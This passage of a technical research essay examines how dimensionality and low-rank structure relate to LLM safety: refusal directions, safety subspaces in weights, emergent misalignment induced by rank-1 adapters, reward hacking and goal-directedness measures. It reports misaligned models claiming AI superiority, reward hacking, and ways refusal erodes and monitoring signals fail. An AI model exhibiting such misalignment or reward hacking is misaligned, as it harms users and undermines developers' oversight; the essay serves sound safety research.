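where $f_{\max}$ is the share of refusals that begin with the most common token. If 80% begin the same way, the stable rank is 1.25. With ten equally common openings, it is 10. The model's current predictions and its later computations distort this signal, so the activations needn't have the same rank. Still, Labunets found that more varied openings went with higher stable ranks in the activations and made refusal harder to remove. The evidence comes from one small model, but it suggests that a low dimension can come from repetitive training text, even if the model's understanding of harm is much richer.

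Ordinary measurements of activation dimension could miss refusal entirely. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) ranked directions in OLMo 3 by how much activations vary along them. The post-trained model's refusal direction ranked at the bottom. In the base model, the difference between harmful and harmless requests ranked at the 37th percentile, and its cosine similarity with the later refusal direction was only 0.155. Training apparently put refusal in a direction along which activations vary very little, so a participation ratio would barely reflect it.

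### A small space of characters in a large space of activations

Developers train models to play a character, the helpful assistant, as well as to refuse. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how many ways a model's character can vary, using Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and asked every role the same 240 questions. For each role, they averaged the middle-layer activations over the answers that stayed in character to get a role vector. Some roles got separate vectors for full and partial role-play, so each model had between 377 and 463.

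Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, explained 70% of the variance among these vectors. The largest component ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles like consultant and reviewer. But on 18,777 assistant responses to ordinary chats, the persona components explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations.

A claim that a model has a low-dimensional character needs both numbers. The first describes averages over many answers to the same questions, which removes most of the variation in content. It supports the claim that characters differ in only a few main ways. The second measures how much of the variation in the model's ordinary activity those differences explain. Ten random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would typically explain well under 1%, so the share is large for so few directions. But most of the variation has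 other sources, probably the content and syntax of the responses.

The second number also makes overall dimension a poor measure of character. Suppose that ten equal persona directions hold 25% of the variance, and 300 other equal directions hold the remaining 75%. The participation ratio is

$$\frac{1}{10 \times 0.025^2 + 300 \times 0.0025^2} \approx 123 .$$

If training removed all variation in character and changed nothing else, the ratio would rise to 300 because the remaining variance would be perfectly even. The model could then play only one character, yet its effective dimensionality would be more than twice that of the original. A researcher would have to measure variance among the role vectors to detect the loss.

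Post-training doesn't seem to have created this small space. Lu and colleagues ran the post-trained Gemma's answers through its base model and found nearly identical components, which suggests that the main distinctions between characters come from pretraining. The base model only processed these answers, so the result doesn't show that it would generate text in such a variety of characters.

The default assistant sat near one end of the largest component, within 3% of the full range across roles, and at intermediate positions on the next nine. Post-training may therefore have moved the model's default to one edge of an existing space without shrinking it. Effective dimensionality can't detect such a uniform shift.

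### Safety in the weights

Safety training could also be low-dimensional in the weights. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) found that the weight change from safety training acted through a few directions, which mainly responded to unsafe prompts. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how few directions would be enough to make a model safe. They trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on human preferences and split the change in each weight matrix into components, ordered by size. Adding only the six largest components of each change to the original weights made the model practically as safe as the fully trained one.

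Later training on ordinary tasks weakened these components, and models lost more safety when the components' share of the total weight change fell further. The team then tried strengthening the six components before the later training. After training on a harmless set of instructions, harmful requests succeeded 7% of the time with the strengthening and 52% without it. After training on mathematics, they never succeeded with the strengthening and succeeded 11% of the time without it. Accuracy on mathematics problems was only slightly lower with the strengthening, at 36.5% compared with 37.1%.

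In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether such directions affect only safety. In five Llama and Qwen models, they took the largest directions of the weight change from alignment and separately trained the aligned models on mathematics and on harmful answers. Keeping only the part of each later weight change that lay along the alignment directions improved mathematics in the first case and increased harmfulness in the second, both by more than keeping an equally large part along random directions.

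Another test used training data that was one-fifth harmful. Removing the part of the update along the alignment directions reduced harmfulness and mathematical ability together. If those directions were specific to safety, harmfulness should have fallen more. The team also compared the main directions of different weight changes and found the closest match between harmful training and mathematics training. A shared safety subspace should have made the directions for alignment and harmful training especially similar, because the two have opposite effects on safety. Activations from harmful prompts also sometimes overlapped more with those from useful prompts than with those from other harmful prompts.

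These results are compatible with the six-component result because the two groups tested different things. Perin and colleagues showed that a few components are sufficient for refusal and that strengthening them protects it. Ponkshe and colleagues showed that the main alignment directions are not exclusive to refusal. A few directions can have a large effect on safety because they have a large effect on the model's behavior in general. The two groups also used subspaces of different sizes. The smallest that Ponkshe and colleagues used contained 1% of the available directions, or about 40 for a matrix with 4,096, so they didn't test the six largest alone.

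In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) take a third position, that training can keep safety largely separate from existing abilities. They trained models on about 4,000 attacks paired with safe answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, low-rank adapters reduced the success rate of one set of attacks from 18.3% to 0.45%, while general scores fell by less than 2%. Training all the weights on the same examples reduced the attack success rate to 0.05%, but accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 54% to 9%. The adapters' changes were largely perpendicular to the main directions of the original weights.

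The result shows that a low-dimensional weight change can add refusals with little loss of other abilities. The loss was larger in Mistral 7B, where some general scores fell by 5% to 6%. The team chose the adapters' low rank before training, so the rank is not a finding about safety. A change that avoids the original weights' main directions also isn't necessarily specific to safety, because a later task could change the weights in the same directions.

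### Harmful prompts can have a different dimension

The dimension of a model's activations can depend on whether a prompt is malicious, even if the model doesn't change. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) treated the tokens of a single prompt as a cloud of points and estimated its intrinsic dimension at every layer of Llama 3 8B. A simple linear classifier trained on these estimates learned to separate malicious prompts from benign ones before the model wrote anything. Each test used 3,000 prompts of each kind. The table compares this classifier's accuracy with that of a similar one trained on the entropy of the next-token predictions at each layer, and with that of two models built to detect unsafe text.

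| Data set | Intrinsic dimension | Prediction entropy | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 94% | 96% | 64% | 58% |
| Jailbreak | 92% | 65% | 53% | 52% |
| Attack | 90% | 98% | 80% | 67% |

These prompts were 500 to 1,000 tokens long. On prompts of 100 to 200 tokens, the dimension-based classifier's accuracy was 79%, 60% and 89%, partly because short prompts give the estimator fewer points.

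The classifier may be detecting unusual text more than harmful intent. Prompts that the model predicted less accurately had a higher intrinsic dimension, and shuffling a text's tokens raised it further. In the attack data set, the benign examples were ordinary documents rather than requests to a chatbot, so style alone could have distinguished many of them from the attacks. A classifier trained on one data set often worked on another, so a quirk of one data set is less likely to be the whole explanation.

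None of this shows that a model has become safer or more dangerous. But anyone comparing checkpoints has to make sure the proportion of malicious prompts is the same for each.

### What a fall after safety training means

Some fall in effective dimensionality is expected on harmful prompts, because safety training teaches a model to give similar replies, often with the same opening words, to very different requests. If the fall appears only on those prompts, and the model still answers harmless requests as well and as variedly as before, the fall probably hasn't damaged the model's abilities. A fall on general web text needs another explanation, because the effective rank of Tülu's activations rose during SFT and DPO, the methods most of these studies used for safety training.

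A fall in dimensionality that doesn't harm ability can still leave safety brittle. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) measured how strongly small changes in the weights alter a model's outputs, and found that safety depended on fewer weight directions than ordinary ability did. The most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the total sensitivity for safety, compared with 27% for ability. Further training on harmless data concentrated the sensitivity for safety in the later layers and reduced accuracy on science questions by about 10%, while refusals dropped much more sharply. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. Fine-tuning may at first avoid the few directions that matter for safety, but the curvature of its loss can steer it back toward them. In this theory, the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time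 does sixteen times as much damage.

A higher dimension doesn't guarantee safety. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) fine-tuned three models on the thousand examples it ranked as most damaging to safety, and others on the thousand it ranked as least damaging. The more damaging examples produced a higher effective rank on harmful instructions, especially in deeper layers. Models trained on them had probably begun to treat harmful requests as different tasks to carry out, instead of refusing them all in much the same way. A developer who aimed only to raise the dimension could therefore make a model less safe.

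*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model to refuse through several directions, each of which can trigger a refusal when the others are missing. The useful measure is the number of directions that must fail before the model stops refusing, which an eigenspectrum doesn't show. Developers can test this by removing known refusal directions from a copy of the model, or by fine-tuning the copy on harmless data, and then counting how many harmful requests it still refuses.

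## Emergent misalignment and low-rank weight changes

Changing each weight matrix along six directions was enough to make Llama 2 refuse harmful requests, and changes along even fewer directions can make a model broadly harmful. The rank of a weight change, meaning the number of independent directions in which it alters a matrix, is therefore a poor guide to how much behavior it affects. Researchers have described the weight changes from reinforcement learning both as nearly full rank and as practically rank 1.

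### Rank, size and effect

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, which the paper defines to include DPO. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same, compared with 6% to 15% during SFT. Yet in the four models for which the paper reports ranks, the changes to the weight matrices had, on average, more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. A change can be both sparse and full rank. For example, only 0.1% of the entries in a 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix are nonzero, but its rank is 1,000.

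Some of the sparsity comes from rounding. Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 changes a weight of 0.01 but not a weight of 1. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised the learning rate so that fewer updates were too small to store, and the apparent sparsity largely disappeared. Rounding may also inflate the rank, since a matrix of tiny, unrelated rounding errors usually has full rank.

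Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, split each matrix's change into pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i \, u_i v_i^{\top} .$$

Each piece responds to one direction $v_i$ in the layer's input and writes along one direction $u_i$ in its output, with strength $\sigma_i$. The team kept only the strongest piece in each matrix, scaled it up to the size of the whole change and added it to the original model. For models trained with reinforcement learning, the resulting model reached, on average, 99% of the fully trained model's accuracy on reasoning problems.

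In models trained with DAPO, an RLVR algorithm, the strongest piece of the change was 19.3% as large as the whole change, measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries. It therefore had only about 3.7% of the squared size, or energy. A matrix with one singular value of 1 and 4,095 of 0.08 would give nearly the same percentages.

| Measure | Value for this matrix |
|---|---|
| Algebraic rank | 4,096 |
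| Participation ratio (squared singular values) | 634 |
| Strongest piece's share of energy | 3.7% |
| Strongest piece's share of the effect on an input along $v_1$ | 100% |

The last row differs from the others because a layer's inputs don't vary equally in all directions. For an input $x$, the weight change adds $\sum_i \sigma_i u_i (v_i \cdot x)$ to the layer's output. If $x$ points along $v_1$, every other term is zero, however much energy the other pieces have in total. A weight change can therefore be nearly full rank even though one piece with a small share of its energy has the dominant effect on the output.

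The experiment scaled up the strongest piece, so it doesn't show that this piece produced 99% of the gain in the original training run. At full size, the piece was about five times as strong as it had been in that run. It worked best at about 0.7 times full size, which is still more than three times its original strength. "Rank 1" means one direction per matrix, so a model with 36 layers and seven matrices in each would still change along 252 directions.

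Other kinds of training gave very different results on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

| Training | Strongest piece's share of size | Accuracy with that piece alone, relative to the full model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| DPO | 11.4% | 62.3% |
| RLVR with DAPO | 19.3% | 100% |

The last column compares accuracies, not gains in accuracy, so 2.5% means the scaled-up SFT piece left the model almost unable to solve these problems. Cai and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning differs from SFT partly because the model trains on its own answers, which keeps it close to its starting point. The average SFT change was about a thousand times as large as the DAPO change.

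### Weight spectra that barely move

A developer could also compare the singular values of the whole weight matrices before and after training. Zhu and colleagues found that RLVR left the values nearly identical and barely rotated the leading singular directions, while SFT changed both much more. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) examined twelve sequences of post-training stages in *GRRR* and found that the relative sizes of the singular values barely changed even after SFT, with the cosine similarity between the old and new lists always above 0.9999.

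The two groups may disagree about SFT partly because they used different measures. Cosine similarity ignores uniform scaling, so multiplying every singular value by 1.05 leaves the similarity at exactly 1, while the measure Zhu and colleagues used would give a shift of 5%.

A stable spectrum is compatible with a large change in behavior. Consider a layer that copies its two inputs to its two outputs, and a rank-1 change that makes it swap them:

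$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The old and new matrices both have singular values of 1 and 1. If the first output makes a model refuse and the second makes it comply, the change reverses the model's response to every request that activates only one of the inputs.

Qi and colleagues tested whether real models depend on changes to the singular values. They removed the part of each weight change that only strengthened or weakened the original model's directions, and kept the parts that connected inputs to different outputs. In 24 of 25 cases where training had improved mathematical ability, the average score stayed within 4.3 points of the fully trained model's. The exception was a small model trained on the answers of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, whose score dropped by 20.3 points.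 It often got stuck reconsidering its work, and wrote "Wait" an average of 172 times per answer, up from 46. A monitor that tracked only singular values would have missed most of what the other models learned.

### Broad harm from nine small adapters

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident in models trained to write insecure code. The models' answers to unrelated questions sometimes included claims that AI is superior to humans or that women are biologically inferior to men. In the usual test, researchers ask a model eight open-ended questions many times each, and another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50.

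Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B by training nine rank-1 adapters, each in a different layer, on bad medical advice. Afterward, 11.25% of the model's answers to the general questions were misaligned. A version with 336 adapters of rank 32 reached 18.8%. The larger version had more than a thousand times as many adapter directions but less than twice the misalignment rate.

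A rank-1 adapter changes a matrix by $b a^{\top}$, so it adds

$$b \, (a \cdot x)$$

to the layer's output. The vector $a$ determines how strongly the adapter responds to an input, and $b$ is the direction it adds, which is the same for every token in every conversation.

The team found a direction for misalignment the same way researchers find the refusal direction, by comparing a misaligned model's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. When the team added this direction to the original chat model's activations, up to half of its answers were misaligned. Removing a misalignment direction from the nine-adapter model's activations reduced its misalignment rate from 11.25% to about 1%.

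The direction also transferred to other models. When the team took it from the nine-adapter medical model and removed it from a 336-adapter model trained on dangerous sports advice, the misalignment rate fell from 20.2% to 4.5%. Both models therefore depended on much the same direction, despite their different training data and numbers of adapters.

An adapter doesn't have to write along the misalignment direction. The team trained a model with a single rank-1 adapter, whose vector $b$ had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction at the same layer. Two random directions in a 5,000-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.014, so 0.04 is slightly above chance, but the two vectors are still nearly perpendicular.

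Both directions may cause misalignment because later layers respond to them in similar ways. For example, if a later layer adds two coordinates together, changing either one by the same amount has the same effect on its output. In the real model, the changes that the two directions caused in later activations had a cosine similarity of 0.42. The small overlap between the directions also contributed, since removing the misalignment direction from $b$ reduced misalignment by 30%. Removing that direction from the activations at that layer reduced misalignment by 76%. Comparing an adapter's weights with a known harmful direction could therefore miss most of the adapter's harmful effect, so it is safer to compare the activations the weights produce.

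Two of the nine rank-1 adapters seemed to specialize in medical misalignment and six in misalignment on other subjects, although all nine had the same training data.

### Why the broad change can be easier to learn

A model trained only on bad medical advice can also give bad advice on other subjects. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), a later paper by Soligo and colleagues argues that this broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to the training task. A rank-1 adapter shows how the broad solution could be more efficient, because it needs a smaller weight change, and more stable, because small disturbances affect it less.

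Suppose medical questions produce the input $(5, 1)$ and all other questions produce $(5, -1)$. The first coordinate is the same for all questions, and the second distinguishes medical questions from the rest. Training requires the adapter to respond to medical questions with a strength $a \cdot x$ of 1. The table compares the smallest vector $a$ that meets this requirement with the smallest one that also gives a strength of 0 for all other questions.

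| | Broad solution | Narrow solution |
|---|---|---|
| Vector $a$ | $(0.192, 0.038)$ | $(0.1, 0.5)$ |
| Length of $a$ | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Response to medical questions | 1 | 1 |
| Response to other questions | 0.92 | 0 |
| Change in response if the second coordinate shifts by 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

Both solutions have rank 1 and fit the medical examples equally well. The broad solution uses a vector less than half as long and is much less sensitive to a disturbance in the topic coordinate. Training that starts from zero and includes no examples of good advice on other topics is unlikely to find the narrow solution. How far the harm spreads depends on how similar other inputs are to the training examples, which rank doesn't measure.

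There is some evidence for this in real models. According to Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* found that a prompt's distance to the center of the training data, measured before fine-tuning, could predict whether the prompt would get a harmful response afterward.

Fine-tuning may produce misaligned answers even without harmful training examples. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, fine-tuned models on unusual aesthetic preferences and on a fondness for scatological content. By the usual test, 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers, respectively, were misaligned, about the same as the 4.0% that an earlier study reported after training on misaligned code. A few percent of misaligned answers is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything specifically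 malicious. Comparisons need a control model with equally narrow but harmless training.

### When behavior changes during training

If misalignment appeared suddenly, an internal signal might give some warning. Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that rank-1 adapters learn the direction for misalignment within a short window of training steps. The gradient norm, which measures how steeply the loss changes with the weights, peaks around that time.

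Arnold and Lörch (2025) compared this peak in the gradient norm with changes in the model's outputs. They used order parameters, a physics term for quantities that change sharply when a system changes state, as when water freezes. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), they found that behavior changed well after the peak, so the peak could serve as an early warning.

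One possible reason for the delay is that the gradient reflects how fast the adapter is changing, while behavior depends on how strong it has become. Suppose its strength follows an S-shaped curve,

$$s(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t/20}} ,$$

where $t$ is the number of training steps before or after the moment of fastest growth. If misaligned answers become common only when the strength reaches 0.8, they appear $20 \ln 4$, or about 28, steps after that moment. The lag would then depend on the threshold, and a model could pass the peak and never reach it.

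The warning signal itself may not be reliable. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-14B and risky financial advice, using either one rank-1 adapter or rank-32 adapters throughout the model. They alternated between harmful and safe advice and saved a checkpoint every five steps. To detect sudden turns in the adapter's path, they computed

$$\cos\left(v_{t-5} - v_t, \; v_{t+5} - v_t\right) ,$$

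where $v_t$ is the adapter's vector at step $t$. This is −1 if the vector keeps moving in a straight line and 1 if it turns back on itself.

Both harmful phases could produce misalignment, but only the first showed a clear spike in this measure, at about step 200. That spike didn't match the rise in misaligned answers. Later phases had many smaller peaks, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The gradient norm's only clear peak was also at about step 200, and the team considered it spurious. These results come from one model and mainly one data set, and the paper appears to compare the path of the rank-1 adapter with misalignment scores from the rank-32 version. The results are still a reason not to rely on either signal alone.

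The experiment also produced a false result about recovery. About forty safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and further harmful training didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and when the team made the lengths similar, harmful training could make the model misaligned again.

### When personas become less distinct

In most explanations of emergent misalignment, fine-tuning moves the assistant toward a darker character that the model learned in pretraining. Costa and Vicente propose that the model also becomes worse at keeping characters distinct and consistent, which they call persona-model collapse. This collapse could reduce the dimension of the persona space, whereas moving the assistant along existing directions between characters would leave it unchanged.

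The experiment covered four model families, each in three versions: the original, one fine-tuned on insecure code, and one fine-tuned the same way on secure code. Each version played 100 personas, such as a tour guide specializing in Himalayan plants. As each persona, it answered thirty questions about morality ten times each, on a scale from 0 to 5.

Two metrics summarize the answers. Let $\mu_{pq}$ be the average answer of persona $p$ to question $q$, and $\sigma_{pq}$ the standard deviation of its ten answers. Susceptibility, $S$, is the standard deviation of $\mu_{pq}$ across personas, averaged over questions. Robustness, $R$, is the inverse of the average $\sigma_{pq}$:

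$$S = \operatorname{mean}_q \big[\operatorname{sd}_p(\mu_{pq})\big], \qquad R = \frac{1}{\operatorname{mean}_{p,q}(\sigma_{pq})} .$$

$S$ is high when different personas give very different answers, and $R$ is high when the same persona gives nearly the same answer each time.

After training on insecure code, $S$ rose by 70% on average and $R$ fell by 75%. The table compares the two kinds of training where figures are available for both.

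| Measure | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Change in $R$, average of four families | −60% | −75% |
| Change in $S$, GPT-4o on a personality questionnaire | +1% | +88% |
| GPT-4o's moral ratings at 0 or 5 (originally 19%) | 48% | 73% |
| Change in participation ratio, last layer of Qwen3 | About −3.5% | −10.5% |

Fine-tuning on secure code also caused most of the fall in $R$, so a developer who compared the insecure model only with the original would have wrongly attributed most of the instability to the code being insecure. The rise in $S$ is more specific to harmful training. Training on bad medical, financial or sports advice caused a smaller rise, between 4% and 16% in two Qwen models, while good medical advice lowered $S$ slightly. None of the four families showed a clear loss of general knowledge.

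A higher $S$ may sound like the opposite of collapse. But $S$ depends on the size of the differences between personas, and the participation ratio doesn't. Suppose that four personas answer two questions with

$$(2, 2), \; (2, 3), \; (3, 2), \; (3, 3) \qquad \text{before and} \qquad (0, 0), \; (0, 0), \; (5, 5), \; (5, 5) \qquad \text{after}.$$

The personas now disagree more strongly, so $S$ rises from 0.5 to 2.5, but their answers differ along only one dimension, so the participation ratio of the answers falls from 2 to 1.

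Costa and Vicente measured the participation ratio inside Qwen3-235B, using its activations at the end of 1,000 prompts that each assigned a persona. Averaged over all 94 layers, the insecure model's change from the original was 0.5 percentage points lower than the secure model's, but at the last layer the difference was about seven points. Fine-tuning made both models' ordinary answers much less coherent, but the secure model's were slightly worse, so lost coherence probably doesn't explain the difference.

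Seven points is still a small effect, and each kind of training had only one run. Oskin's normal training runs differed by about 8% when only the random seed changed, although two fine-tunes of the same model may vary less than models trained from scratch. The evidence from the models' answers is stronger because it comes from several models and questionnaires. Without an assigned persona, most of the insecure models gave high ratings to all kinds of moral concern. The original models gave low ratings to care and fairness when told to play toxic characters, so adopting such a character doesn't explain the insecure models' answers.

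### Reward hacking can add directions

Misbehavior can also add a new kind of output. In RLHF, a language model may learn to exploit errors in the reward model, which is called reward hacking. For example, it may write repetitive or overcautious answers that score highly without being useful.

*InfoRM* (2024) looks for reward hacking in the internal space of a specially trained reward model, which compresses each answer to the information needed to predict human preferences. The method clusters the RLHF model's answers in this space and measures the distance from each cluster's center to the nearest answer from the earlier SFT model. The Cluster Separation Index, which summarizes these distances, jumped during training when a group of outlying answers appeared. The method didn't work with ordinary reward models, where outliers had little relation to reward hacking.

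A follow-up by Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, found similar outliers with four language models and fifteen data sets. It replaced the clusters with the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d^2 = (x - \mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu) ,$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the SFT model's answers. Dividing by the covariance makes a shift count for more along a direction in which the SFT answers hardly vary. If those answers follow a normal distribution, $d^2$ has a known distribution, so the team could flag answers so distant that fewer than 1% of SFT answers would be further away. The share of flagged answers estimates how severe the reward hacking is.

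Outliers of this kind can raise or lower a participation ratio. Suppose normal answers have a variance of 1 along ten directions and 0.01 along an eleventh, and one answer in ten shifts along the eleventh.

| Shift of the outliers | Shift in standard deviations | Participation ratio of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 30 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 4.0 |

In both cases, the outliers are extremely unusual compared with the normal answers. The smaller shift adds a direction with about as much variance as the others, so the ratio rises. The larger shift gives that direction much more variance than the others, so the ratio falls. A developer who watched only for a fall in the ratio would miss the first case and might mistake the second for a loss of variety, when the model had in fact begun to produce something new.

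A distance measure doesn't show whether an unusual answer is bad. A model that found a better way to explain a proof might also produce outliers, so someone still has to read the flagged answers.

### Dimension counts and known directions

When a developer already knows a direction for the behavior in question, projecting activations onto it is better evidence than counting dimensions. If $v$ is a known direction of length 1, the projection

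$$(\mu_{\text{after}} - \mu_{\text{before}}) \cdot v$$

measures how far the average activation has moved toward the behavior. A uniform shift changes this number but not the participation ratio. The sign also has a meaning, since a positive projection on a misalignment direction points toward harm. A fall in dimension has no such interpretation.

Several experiments support this approach. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature inside a model. Its activity distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones, and sometimes predicted that a training procedure would cause misalignment before any appeared in sampled answers. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues examined four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) and found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and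 manipulation. Strengthening single features made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and steering features in misaligned models brought their rates of misaligned answers nearly back to normal. The participation ratio has no comparable causal test, because many different changes to the activations can lower it by the same amount.

Projecting activations onto a known direction detects only what that direction represents. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found that models with similar overall misalignment rates could behave badly in very different ways, so a single projection could miss another kind of harm that a model has learned. The participation ratio of persona activations could detect a change that nobody had a direction for, as it may have done in Qwen3. Such a change would be a reason to look for the direction responsible, compare it with a harmlessly fine-tuned control,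 and test whether removing it changes the model's answers.

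## Whether a fall shows that a model has acquired goals

Emergent misalignment does not require a goal, because a model can give harmful answers to all kinds of questions without working toward any outcome. The claim that a fall in effective dimensionality reveals a goal is stronger, and depends on an argument with three steps:

1. A goal makes a system's behavior predictable from a few variables, such as the outcome it pursues and the obstacles in its way.
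2. Predictable behavior varies in fewer directions.
3. A fall in dimension is therefore evidence that the system has acquired a goal.

Step 1 is reasonable for outcomes but often wrong for actions. If a commuter is determined to be at work by nine, we can predict where they will be at nine, but to predict their route we would need to know which roads are closed and which trains are late.

The mistake in step 2 is to equate predictability with a lack of variety. A program that reverses any text it receives is completely predictable, yet its outputs are as varied as its inputs. If a program instead flips a coin to decide whether to answer "yes" or "no" to every question in a survey, its answers are unpredictable but vary along only one direction.

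Step 3 would need more support even if the other two steps were true. A fall is evidence of a goal only if it is more common in training runs that produce goals than in runs that don't. Ordinary training can lower the dimension by removing wrong answers, by mode collapse or by finding a simpler description of the data, and none of these involves a goal.

### Actions and outcomes on a grid

Suppose several agents move around a four-by-four grid, each starting from all 16 squares in turn. A move into a wall does nothing. One agent walks to the top right corner, moving horizontally first and then vertically. Another always moves up three times. The table also includes an agent that walks to the nearest corner in the same way and one that takes three random steps.

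| Agent | Different action sequences | Different final squares |
|---|---|---|
| Walks to the top right corner | 16 | 1 |
| Walks to the nearest corner | 9 | 4 |
| Always moves up three times | 1 | 4 |
| Takes three random steps | Up to 64 | Up to 16 |

The corner agent needs a different action sequence for every start, including an empty one when it starts in the corner. The upward agent repeats one sequence and ends in the top-row square above its start. If training turned the corner agent into the upward agent, the number of action sequences would fall from 16 to 1 as the goal disappeared, so here the agent without the goal has the lower action dimension.

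The participation ratio gives the same result. If we write each sequence as the number of steps right and steps up, the corner agent's actions vary equally along two directions, so the ratio for actions is 2. Its final position never changes, so the ratio for outcomes is undefined (zero divided by zero). For the upward agent, the ratio is undefined for actions and 1 for outcomes.

Varied actions aren't enough to show a goal either, since the random agent varies its actions without having one. Counting outcomes doesn't show whether an agent has a goal, because the upward agent and the nearest-corner agent each end in one of four squares. Only the agents with goals act in ways that fit their circumstances.

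A researcher can test this by giving each start the action sequence from another, randomly chosen start. The corner agent's sequences then reach the corner 35% of the time, down from 100%. Swapping makes no difference to the upward agent, which has only one sequence. The random agent's final squares remain equally likely. But an agent that had memorized sixteen routes would give the same result as the corner agent, so the researcher should also block a square on the usual route and see whether the agent finds another.

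### Outcomes that stay the same despite disturbances

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) gives a way to quantify how narrowly a process hits its target. It requires a preference ordering over the possible outcomes and a way of counting them. In bits, the optimization power is

$$\log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the one achieved}} .$$

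The corner agent reaches one square out of 16, so it scores 4 bits. The formula has no term for the variety of actions. It also requires choosing the preference ordering in advance, since any outcome would get the highest score under an ordering that ranked it first. If we assume the upward agent prefers the top row to all other squares, it scores 2 bits, even though it never responds to its surroundings and stops in the top row only because of the wall.

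Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) gives more weight to how a system responds to disturbances. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, even when something disturbs it along the way. The system includes both the thing doing the optimizing and the thing it changes, such as a team of builders and the house. This definition describes the corner agent better than a count of its actions would. But a marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push, so concentrated outcomes can result from simple physics.

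Even when a system does control its outcomes, their effective dimensionality may not fall. Suppose that disturbances $s$ push an outcome along ten independent directions with a variance of 1 each, and that an agent's action cancels a fraction $k$ of the disturbance:

$$a = -k s, \qquad y = s + a = (1-k)\,s .$$

The actions have variance $k^2$ in each of the ten directions, and the outcomes $y$ have variance $(1-k)^2$ in each. Since neither variance depends on the direction, both the actions and the outcomes have a participation ratio of 10 for any $k$ between 0 and 1.

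| Agent's correction | Participation ratio of actions | Participation ratio of outcomes | Total variance of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Undefined | 10 | 10 |
| 90% along three directions | 3 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| 90% along all ten directions | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |

The agent in the last row has removed 99% of the variance in its outcomes, yet neither participation ratio is lower than 10. The agent in the middle row controls much less but shows a fall in participation ratio. A researcher looking for goals should therefore also report the total variance of outcomes, which the participation ratio does not measure.

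### Formal measures of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the idea that goals help us predict behavior into a formula. They ask how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues some outcome than by guessing at random. For one decision $D$ among $n$ actions in a situation $S$, their measure is

$$\text{MEG} = \max_{\beta} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \pi_\beta(D \mid S) - \ln \frac{1}{n}\right] .$$

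Here $\pi_\beta$ models an agent that chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta U}$, where $U$ is the expected value of the action's outcome. The parameter $\beta$ represents the agent's competence. At $\beta = 0$ the agent acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the best action more reliably.

Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right, equally often. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction is a model agent that does the same, and the score is

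$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 = 0.19 .$$

A mouse that always goes toward the cheese gets the maximum score of 0.69. A mouse that always goes left is just as predictable, but knowing where the cheese is doesn't help us predict its choice, so its score is zero. The mouse pursuing the cheese uses two actions and the other uses one, so pursuing a goal goes with more varied actions here, as it does on the grid.

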